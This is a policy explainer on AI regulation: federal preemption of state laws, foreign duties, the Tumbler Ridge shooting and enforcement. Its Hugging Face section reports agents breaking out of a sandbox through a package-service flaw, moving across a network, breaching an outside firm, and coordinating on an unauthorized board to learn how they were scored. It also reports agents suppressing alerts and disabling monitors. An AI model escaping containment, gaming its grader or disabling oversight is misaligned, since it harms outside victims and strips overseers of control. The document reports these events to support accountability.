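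The public body must also write the final text itself. Khan suggests that CAISI publish its methods and have outsiders validate them. For example, CAISI could ask every developer and several universities to propose a measure of automated AI research, then have a laboratory with no ties to developers test each one on past models. A measure that gave a low score to a model known to have greatly sped up research would be a poor choice, whoever proposed it. Developers could comment on the results, but CAISI would choose the measure, set the threshold and publish its reasons.

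## Which government's rules apply

A developer that helps Congress write a federal rule usually hopes the rule will preempt, or replace, state laws on the same subject. Congress can override state laws that conflict with a federal one, and it can bar states from regulating a subject altogether. In AI policy, preemption would be part of an exchange in which developers accept federal duties, such as audits and incident reports, and no longer have to follow separate laws in California, New York and Illinois.

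### What Congress has considered

The first serious attempt in Congress to override state AI laws was a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, included in a 2025 budget bill. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, writes that it would have replaced state AI laws with "essentially nothing". On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill, according to the law firm Proskauer.

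President Trump then tried to act without Congress. His executive order of December 2025 created a unit to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a federal review of those laws. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law. To block one, the unit has to persuade a judge that it violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute, and Congress has passed no statute on frontier AI. California's law is still in force a year later.

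On March 20, 2026, the White House published a framework for legislation and asked Congress to pass it by the end of the year. The framework would override state laws that place "undue burdens" on AI, including laws on how companies develop models. It would also limit states' power to penalize a developer when someone else uses its model unlawfully. States could still enforce general laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud. The law firm Proskauer finds the limits of this protection for developers unclear. If a criminal used a model to impersonate a bank, for example, the state could prosecute the criminal but perhaps not fine the developer. None of the main provisions that Proskauer describes would require a developer to test a frontier model or report an incident.

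The Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June, offers a more balanced exchange. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and hire auditors licensed by CAISI, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. In return, for three years states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model".

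As of early December 2026, none of these proposals is law. The current Congress ends on January 3, and any bill it has not passed will have to start again in a Congress controlled by Democrats. The House Democrats' commission on AI has already rejected the Obernolte-Trahan draft as inadequate. The New York and Illinois laws take effect two days before the new Congress meets, so developers will probably have to follow all three state laws for some time.

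### How far the three-year clause reaches

Bullock would accept a federal law that replaced only the three state laws on catastrophic risk, since it would impose stronger versions of the same duties. The draft would probably replace much more state law than that, because it defines development to include choosing training goals, training and fine-tuning a model, and deciding before release whether the model is safe enough.

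Courts may also look at what a state law does in practice, whatever its stated subject. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk. Federal law barred states from adding their own rules for slaughterhouses, and the sales ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated. A state law on selling chatbots could fail in the same way if a company could comply only by retraining its model.

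Bullock therefore expects the clause to displace Texas's ban on developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material, among other laws. It might also displace several states' child-safety rules for chatbots. In Bullock's view, the greater loss would be future laws. States may want to pass stronger laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029 as AI becomes more capable, and the clause would stop them.

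Bullock still wants Congress to fix the draft, because the federal government can do things that states cannot. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could set a minimum quality for safety frameworks. xAI satisfies California's law with one that describes its precautions only in general terms. The department could also write detailed rules for auditors, to limit the evaluator shopping that the Illinois law allows. Serious regulation of AI may become necessary within a few years, and an agency that starts hiring only then will be too late.

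Bullock's main proposed change to the draft is to narrow preemption. The draft should also protect employees who report a serious danger that breaks no law, and specify what happens when an auditor finds a developer's safeguards inadequate. Trahan's office has signalled that it may accept the last two changes. Amending the draft seems better than rejecting it, since officials will otherwise keep using powers such as export controls, which Congress did not design for AI.

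### One national rule, and the gap it could leave

The industry argues for a single national rule because a developer usually sells the same model in every state, so the strictest state can in effect decide how the company builds it for the whole country. People in Texas could end up using models shaped by California legislators they have no vote over. Fifty state laws could also define an incident in fifty different ways, adding to the compliance costs that burden small companies most.

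So far the burden is modest, because the three state laws are nearly identical. A developer can meet the different reporting deadlines by following the shortest. The argument would be much stronger if state laws conflicted, for instance if one state required developers to publish test details that another required them to keep secret. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told Nextgov that the draft would turn today's minimum standards into a ceiling.

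The draft could also block state audits before federal ones are ready. If Congress passed it on March 1, 2027, and the three-year clause took effect that day, Illinois could not begin the audits scheduled for January 2028. If CAISI needed a year to write its rules and six months to license auditors, federal audits would start in September 2028, eight months after the state's would have. But CISA needed about two years just to propose its rules on reporting cyberattacks. At that pace, most of the three years would be over before a licensed auditor started work.

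No state requires government testing before release, so preemption would not end any such tests. But it would stop a state from requiring them while federal testing was not yet ready.

OpenAI and Anthropic deal with this risk differently. Under what OpenAI calls "reverse federalism," states pass similar laws, and Congress then replaces them with a national standard based on them. OpenAI's June blueprint would displace only state laws on the same frontier safety risks, which is close to the narrow exchange Bullock would accept. But OpenAI would make federal testing compulsory only once CAISI had enough staff. If state laws ended when Congress acted, developers could be free of them well before federal testing became compulsory.

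Under Anthropic's proposal, Congress could displace state law only after enacting a regime at least as strong as the proposal's strongest measures. Even then, federal law would replace state rules only on the functions it took over, such as testing for catastrophic risk or licensing evaluators. People could still sue under state law, and a developer could not defend itself merely by showing that it had followed the federal rules.

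This protects the public better, but the condition is very hard to meet. The draft has no clear way to stop a developer that ignores its auditor, so it would probably fail Anthropic's test even if Congress narrowed the draft's preemption clause. A company that insisted on everything on its list could help keep weaker state laws in place for years.

Congress could avoid the gap by ending each state duty only when its federal replacement was working. Illinois's audit requirement, for example, would lapse when CAISI had licensed enough auditors for every large developer. Companies would then have a reason to want CAISI properly funded, because their relief from state law would depend on it.

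### Duties in other countries

A federal law would settle a developer's duties only within the United States. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places with no frontier developer of their own, including the EU, Britain, Japan and India. Five researchers read laws, guidance, strategies and bills published by July 30, 2026. They recorded every provision on assessing severe risks, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents, and noted where a search found none. Outside experts checked the results for each place.

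The study found 382 provisions in 101 documents. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas, but only 22% of all provisions were in binding law. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation, six were binding, and 90 allowed or required organizations to assess themselves. Eleven jurisdictions had a public body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's body could act on its findings.

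These counts describe texts, not what companies do. Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that they based their categories partly on EU law, which helps explain why the EU ranks as the most complete. The counts can also miss informal pressure. One Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey".

| | Register or notify | Disclose | Report serious incidents | Submit to testing |
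|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Notify the Commission of models above the threshold; foreign developers appoint a representative | Technical documents for the AI Office; public summary of training data | Yes, to the AI Office | Developer must test; the AI Office can also evaluate |
| UK | No | No binding duty | No binding duty | By agreement with the AI Security Institute |
| South Korea | Large foreign companies appoint a representative | Results of safety measures go to the government | No binding duty by July; a draft was out for consultation | Developer assesses its own risks |
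| Japan | No | Guidance; checks for government suppliers | Only in government purchasing | By agreement; checks for government suppliers |
| India | No | Platforms label AI-made content | Six-hour rule for cyber incidents; none aimed at developers | Published methods, but no duty |
| China | File public services with the internet regulator | Filing documents; labels on AI-made content | General cyber-incident rules | Security assessment before many public launches |

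South Korea is the hardest to classify. The study's summary says that only the EU imposes a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models, but its detailed findings also count Article 30 of Korea's AI act as one. The inconsistency may stem from the article's wording, which asks companies offering high-impact AI to make an effort to have it certified. Korea has a separate, firmer duty to assess and manage risk, which applies to models above a compute threshold.

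China, which the study leaves out, mainly regulates the services that the public uses. Since 2023, companies whose chatbots could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and file their systems with the regulator. Much of the assessment concerns political content, so passing it is little evidence of whether a model could help someone make a weapon. China has since added rules for AI companions. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had to have theirs evaluated before offering them to the public again, according to TechRadar's *Australia government wants to ban AI chatbots that create ‘emotional intimacy’*.

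A developer could meet most of these duties at once by using its European documents as a base. The difficult cases arise when one country's government cuts off people in another, or asks for something that the company's own rules do not provide for.

### An American order with foreign victims

The Commerce Department's June order to Anthropic targeted foreign users, who had no part in the dispute. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and public bodies in allied countries lost two of the most capable models without warning or contractual remedy. They regained access because Lutnick withdrew the order after 18 days, not because their own governments could compel anyone to restore it.

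As far as is known, no foreign law required Anthropic to keep the models running, so the company could obey the US order without breaking the law elsewhere. But a developer owes its foreign customers some preparation for the next such order. It could promise in its contracts to tell them immediately, refund them, and keep ready a less capable model that the government is unlikely to restrict. This matters most to customers who use a model to defend a hospital or power grid.

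Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that customers protect themselves by negotiating guarantees of access, sharing computing power within a region and keeping open-weight models in reserve. They do not think most countries can afford to train their own frontier models, since the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power.

An open model is a useful backup but not a full substitute for the leading American models. In July 2026, British and American government testers ran Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, on a simulated company network that took 32 steps to break into completely. It reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. The test measured how well the models attacked a network, so it is only a rough guide to how well Kimi would defend one. A country that relied on Kimi would also face American pressure to stop using Chinese models.

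### Canada and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

The Canadian government wanted more from OpenAI, an American company, than any Canadian law clearly required. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including five students at the local secondary school, and then killed herself. OpenAI had shut down her ChatGPT account in June 2025 after flagging it for concerning behaviour, but had not told the police, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

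CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) reports that OpenAI considered contacting police about the account but decided that it did not meet the company's threshold for doing so, "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI argued that reporting too readily invades people's privacy and can bring police to their doors for no good reason. After the shooting, it gave information to the Canadian police. It then discovered that the shooter had evaded the ban by opening a second account.

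Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, met OpenAI's leaders on February 24 and was disappointed that they brought no substantial new safety measures, according to Bloomberg Government's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026). The Logic reported that ministers warned they would change the law if the company did not change its practices. OpenAI soon promised to improve its detection of banned users who return, strengthen its rules for contacting police and set up a direct contact with Canadian law enforcement. But its letter still used the phrase "an imminent and credible risk", as quoted in Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*.

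The word "imminent" is the main weakness of that test. OpenAI closed the account about eight months before the attack, and someone planning that far ahead may never seem to pose an imminent risk. A better rule would let the company report a credible threat to kill even if the threat named no date. No one knows whether a report in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting.

Reporting every suspicion would not work, as the legal scholar Emily Laidlaw argues in The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026). Suppose a company flags 20,000 Canadian accounts a year for violent content, and ten of their owners will attack someone. If it reports them all, police get 2,000 reports for every attacker. If trained reviewers cut this to 500 reports and still catch eight of the ten, police get about 60 per attacker. Police would still frighten many innocent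 people, but they could look into each case.

Roblox, a gaming platform, had also banned the shooter's account, and she had posted elsewhere about her interest in mass killers. Each company saw only the activity on its own platform. Schwab and colleagues found that none of the reporting duties they studied requires anyone to combine reports from different companies.

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34 in June. It would require chatbot companies to act responsibly and have a plan for conversations about suicide or violence (The Canadian Press, *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’*, 2026). A new regulator could impose large fines (Osman and Patriquin, *Online harms bill would give new regulator power to slap massive fines*, 2026). The bill leaves out a duty to report violent content to police, which British Columbia had requested (Fraser Valley Today, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill,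 despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). A parliamentary committee was still hearing witnesses on November 19 (CityNews, *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking*, 2026).

The affair has since moved to the courts. In September, British Columbia's premier, David Eby, accused OpenAI of walking away from mediation and backed 30 new lawsuits by witnesses (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). OpenAI asked an American court to dismiss the victims' cases (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). The province then announced its own suit in California (Mall, *B.C. is filing lawsuit against OpenAI in California*, 2026). No court is known to have decided whether OpenAI was at fault. So far, Canada has obtained promises from the company but has not imposed any new legal duty on it.

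### What a developer owes a country where it only has users

A developer that earns money from people in a country should follow that country's valid laws on the service it offers there, or stop offering it. An Ontario court took a similar view in November, when it ruled that it could hear a copyright case brought by Canadian news organizations against OpenAI. Bennett Jones' *Ontario Court Of Appeal Confirms Jurisdiction Over OpenAI* (2026) explains that OpenAI has no physical presence in Ontario, but the province's courts have jurisdiction because it advertises, makes contracts and licenses its tools there. The court also refused to send the case to the United States, according to Oyen Wiggs Green & Mutala's *Goliath v. Goliath* (2026). It has not yet decided whether OpenAI broke the law.

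The company also owes people abroad the same warnings it would give at home. If it would call the police about a credible threat in Ohio, it should do the same in British Columbia, and it needs to know whom to call there.

A duty to obey local law has limits. Some governments would use a reporting rule to find their critics, and a developer should refuse to hand over a user for political speech, even if that means leaving the market. Reports about threats to life are much easier to defend, especially where independent courts can check what the police do with them. In May, Canada's privacy regulators found that OpenAI had used personal information without valid consent, according to Mondaq's *Canada’s OpenAI Findings*, while Canadian ministers wanted the company to share more information about dangerous users. The two demands are compatible if the law clearly defines which conversations a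 company may pass on.

Small countries can enforce more rules than their size suggests, but mostly rules about services. They can set terms for government purchases and regulate the local banks and hospitals that use a model. Schwab and colleagues found that guidance from financial regulators is often influential because banks already answer to them. A small country will find it much harder to make a developer change how it trains a model. If the country provides 2% of a company's $30 billion revenue, the company will leave rather than spend more than $600 million a year on complying. Ten such countries acting together would put $6 billion of annual revenue at risk.

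The Manchester Compact is a plan for governments to act jointly. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced on November 30 that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek an agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The G20 includes the United States and China, so an agreement could reach the countries where frontier developers are based. But it would bind companies only if governments wrote it into their own laws, which Britain itself has not yet done. The agreement would help smaller countries most if it required developers to send the same incident report to every country where people use the model. A small government would then learn of a danger without having to sue for the information.

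## How the rules are enforced and what developers owe investigators

A large government may also have to sue for information. California has a frontier AI law in force, and OpenAI is based in San Francisco. Yet in November 2026 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over attacks by its AI agents and accused it of obstructing the state's investigation.

### From suspicion to penalty

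An investigation usually starts when officials learn of a possible breach from an incident report, a news story, a victim or an employee. They ask the company for documents and answers, often by letter at first. If they want legal force behind the request, they send a subpoena, a formal demand for evidence. The company can comply, negotiate a narrower request or ask a court to cancel it. If it refuses, the officials have to ask a judge to order compliance. After investigating, officials can drop the matter, settle, or sue for a penalty and an injunction, a court order to change how the company behaves.

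Without going to a judge, the European Commission can demand documents, have experts evaluate a model, and order a developer to reduce a risk or take the model off the market. It can also fine a developer, including for giving incomplete or misleading answers. The developer can challenge the fine in the EU's courts.

| | Who enforces | Largest fine under the AI law | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
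| California | Attorney general, through the courts | $1 million per violation | In force; no known fine |
| New York | Attorney general, through the courts; an office in the Department of Financial Services collects reports | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois | Attorney general, through the courts | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Starts January 1, 2027 |
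| EU | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Powers available since August 2, 2026; no known fine |

Fines under California's SB 53 apply only to large frontier developers, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Smaller developers must also report incidents, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so.

### When a fine deters

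California's legislators cut the maximum fine in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million while the bill was under discussion, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, the smallest that can count as large under the bill, and about 0.003% for one that takes in $30 billion.

The EU's limit is 3% of turnover or €15 million (about $17 million if a euro is worth $1.15), whichever is higher. That would be $900 million for the larger developer and €15 million for the smaller one, because 3% of the smaller developer's turnover is $15 million.

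The draft Great American AI Act would treat each day of a continuing violation as a separate violation, so a report that was 30 days late could cost a developer $30 million. But the Future of Privacy Forum points out that the draft may be weaker than the state laws in one respect, because it appears to cap the fine for a continuing violation at $1 million a day, while a state could try to penalize several violations on the same day.

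How well a fine deters also depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose reporting an accident would cost a developer $20 million in lawsuits and lost sales. If officials have a 10% chance of finding out anyway, hiding the accident saves the developer an expected $18 million before any fine. The fine would have to exceed $180 million to make hiding the accident cost more than reporting it. If the chance of discovery rose to 50%, hiding it would save an expected $10 million, and a fine of just over $20 million would be enough.

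No single fine under the three state laws comes close to either figure. An EU fine could exceed both for the larger company, but for the smaller company it would fall slightly short even at a 50% chance of discovery. Companies also fear scandal, lost contracts and injunctions, so the deterrent is stronger than the fines alone. Still, the example suggests that a state with low fines has a lot to gain from discovering violations more often.

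### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had switched off the safety filters that normally stop them and confined them to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was a service that fetched software packages. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved across OpenAI's research network to a computer connected to the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, partly with stolen credentials.

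Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on July 16, before anyone had publicly linked it to OpenAI. OpenAI disclosed its part on July 21. Reuters reported that OpenAI did not notice the attack until well after the threat was contained and the FBI had been alerted (*Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*, Insurance Journal, 2026). KQED reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities.

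California's incident law appears to have played no part in this. According to Mission Local, Jonathan Snow of the state's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody was known to have been hurt, so the only category that could have applied was the one for models that deceive their developer. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the breach may have met some parts of that definition but doubts it met them all.

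KQED reads the law as excluding the incident because it happened during a safety evaluation. That reading is debatable, since the exclusion covers tests designed to provoke deception of the developer, and this one was designed to measure hacking. Even if the exclusion didn't apply, the state would have had to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI has since asked California to toughen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

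OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on August 26. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company admitted it missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that this behaviour first appeared in May and that OpenAI concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

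### What METR could examine

On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, another independent safety research group, published a 91-page analysis. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, whereas OpenAI had first said that the models thought Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test.

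The difference matters for preventing a repeat, because hiding the answers better would do little to stop agents from trying to find out how their grader works. The outside analysis also gave readers more to check. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, criticizes OpenAI's own report for quoting almost none of the models' reasoning, while METR's report does quote it.

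But OpenAI set narrow terms. It asked METR and Redwood to look only at July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They also agreed not to examine whether the company had acted properly on what it knew and when it knew it, Mission Local reports. The analysis is therefore good evidence about the agents, but it reveals little about the managers' conduct and cannot settle the question a court would most want answered, which is whether somebody saw the warnings in May or June and let the tests continue.

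### The states step in

Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to Altman in early August. They told OpenAI to keep all material "relating in any way" to the intrusion, as quoted in MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). They also asked the company to protect employees who reported harmful conduct and to stop the tests until it could show they were safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

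Alabama announced a subpoena on August 24. California opened a formal investigation in September and served its own subpoena at the end of the month, asking about other incidents as well. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports that Florida asked a court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI's frontier work unless a third party oversaw it.

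California was the first state to sue over the attacks, on November 16. Its Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief makes two claims, both of kinds far older than SB 53. The first, under the state's Unfair Competition Law, is that OpenAI let its agents enter other organizations' systems and misled the public about how safely it tested its models. The second is that its testing is a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with the rights of the community.

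The state alleges that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" and resulted from a culture that put growth ahead of safety. It describes similar attacks discovered later, including some on foreign government databases that held sensitive health information. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

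The complaint alleges that OpenAI refused to give investigators details of all the incidents it knew about. The company allegedly answered the subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) also reports an accusation that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety.

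OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Pusateri pointed to the technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new way of identifying misbehaving agents. He said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would keep doing so.

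No court has ruled on any of this. The claim that OpenAI should have seen the attack coming looks fairly strong, because the company has admitted missing warnings. NPR reports that OpenAI also admitted failing to monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. The outcome of the nuisance claim is harder to predict, because American courts have disagreed about how far nuisance law reaches beyond its traditional uses, and most of the harm California fears has not happened.

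The obstruction claim is difficult to judge from outside. OpenAI supplied the figure of more than 80, which NPR notes is higher than anything the company had published, so OpenAI did tell the state something new. But no one can tell from a count what happened each time, how serious it was or whether one repair would have prevented several of the incidents.

Pusateri is right that other developers have had similar accidents. Anthropic and Meta have both disclosed break-ins by their models, and Bonta said in September that his office was examining Anthropic too, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. That is a good argument for investigating the other developers, but it does little to excuse OpenAI.

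California is seeking an injunction, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The two named defendants are OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its operating company. If a judge counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would come to 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000. If the judge instead counted 100,000 misled customers, the penalties would come to $500 million. California courts have some freedom in how they count violations. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, based on the number of misleading communications about its pelvic mesh implants.

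The injunction could matter more than the money. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that it could require OpenAI to monitor its agents and secure its test environments. A company that disobeys an injunction risks contempt of court.

### Why investigators need whistleblowers

Hugging Face knew it had been attacked, but many accidents have no victim outside the company. If an agent disables a monitor and an engineer switches it back on, officials may hear of it only from the company or from someone who works there. Even a subpoena works much better if officials know which documents to ask for.

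SB 53 protects whistleblowers who manage the risk of critical safety incidents at frontier developers. A developer may not punish or silence these employees for disclosing information to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person within the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. An employee who sues must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report.

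According to the Assembly's analysis, legislators dropped contractors from these protections. This leaves a gap, since an outside specialist hired to attack a model may be the first to see it misbehave. Illinois has protections similar to California's. New York's RAISE Act has none, as CSIS notes, though the state's general whistleblower law covers employees and some contractors who report a serious danger to public safety. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

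### The three dismissed researchers

On October 9, less than two weeks after California served its subpoena, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, the Associated Press reported that month. The company denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

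The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee may have permission to work with an evaluator and still send it something the company has good reason to protect, such as a customer's data. A company may enforce a vague rule against people whose work embarrasses it while ignoring similar breaches by others. The timing invites suspicion but isn't evidence of a motive. To judge the case, the public would need to know what the policy said, what the researchers sent, who had approved it and how OpenAI had treated comparable cases.

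The dispute also exposes a weakness in SB 53. METR is not a government authority or part of OpenAI, so the law may not protect an employee who tells METR about a danger, even if the report is accurate. Outside evaluators rely on a company's staff to tell them where to look. Legislators could extend the protection to employees who make disclosures to an evaluator the company has engaged, provided the evaluator keeps trade secrets confidential. Until then, developers can put in writing what their staff may tell an evaluator and let the evaluator ask for a review if the company disciplines one of the evaluator's contacts.

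### What a developer under investigation should do

As soon as a developer suspects a serious incident, it should stop any automatic deletion of agent logs, written model reasoning, alerts and staff messages, and save a copy of the model involved. Developers also need to keep logs for longer than 30 days as a matter of routine, because a company that deleted them after 30 days would have lost the evidence from May before the attack on Hugging Face began. They need to protect the records from the agents too. According to California's complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

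A developer should say what it knows and what it is still guessing, and correct earlier statements. Its first account of an accident will often be wrong, as OpenAI's account of the agents' motive may have been. Officials can forgive an error more easily than a refusal to correct it. On September 16, OpenAI adopted a sensible rule. It said it would lean towards disclosing incidents "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Reuters also reports that AI firms have often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

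Investigators should be able to examine the decisions people made. An outside evaluator who can read every agent's reasoning but can't ask what managers knew may be able to explain how an accident happened, but not why nobody prevented it. If a company limits the first review to one week for speed, it should commit to a second, broader one.

Retaliation does more harm during an investigation than at other times, because potential witnesses are watching. A developer that has to dismiss a safety employee while officials are investigating should have someone independent of the employee's managers review the decision first. It should also tell staff plainly that confidentiality agreements do not stop them from talking to the authorities.

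### Where a developer may hold back

A developer has rights too, and it can cooperate without admitting fault. A demand for everything "relating in any way" to an incident could cover millions of messages, and the developer may reasonably ask to start with the most relevant ones. It may also contest the state's legal theory while handing over the facts.

Protecting trade secrets from competitors is a weak reason to withhold evidence from investigators, who can usually agree to keep it confidential or ask a judge to order confidentiality. California's SB 53 already takes this approach by barring the Office of Emergency Services from including anything in its annual incident reports that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. Leaks are still a real risk, so a developer could ask officials to inspect its most sensitive material on its own premises.

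Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers about legal advice, but not the underlying facts, as the Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn* in 1981. A company that has its lawyers commission the technical investigation in order to withhold the findings may still have to disclose them. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, because the bank would have needed a similar report even without a lawsuit. A developer can avoid the problem by having engineers write a factual report to share and keeping its lawyers' advice in a separate document that it withholds.

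The constitution also limits what a government can make a company say. xAI sued California in December 2025 over a law that makes developers describe their training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In 2024 a federal appeals court found that another California law was probably unconstitutional because it made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech. These objections are strongest against laws that make a company publish opinions on a disputed subject, and much weaker against a subpoena for existing logs. A company also cannot withhold its records because they might incriminate it, though an individual engineer may refuse to give testimony that might be self-incriminating.

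The most practical objection to openness is that a developer that discloses an accident supplies evidence for lawsuits against it, and might have escaped them by staying quiet. Aviation has a partial solution. American pilots who promptly report their own accidental violations to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator. A state could similarly reduce fines for a developer that reported an accident within days and kept the evidence. In the earlier example, reporting would still cost the company $20 million, so the reduction would help only if the accident exposed the company to a large fine. The reduction should not cover deliberate breaches or protect the company from claims by people it has harmed.
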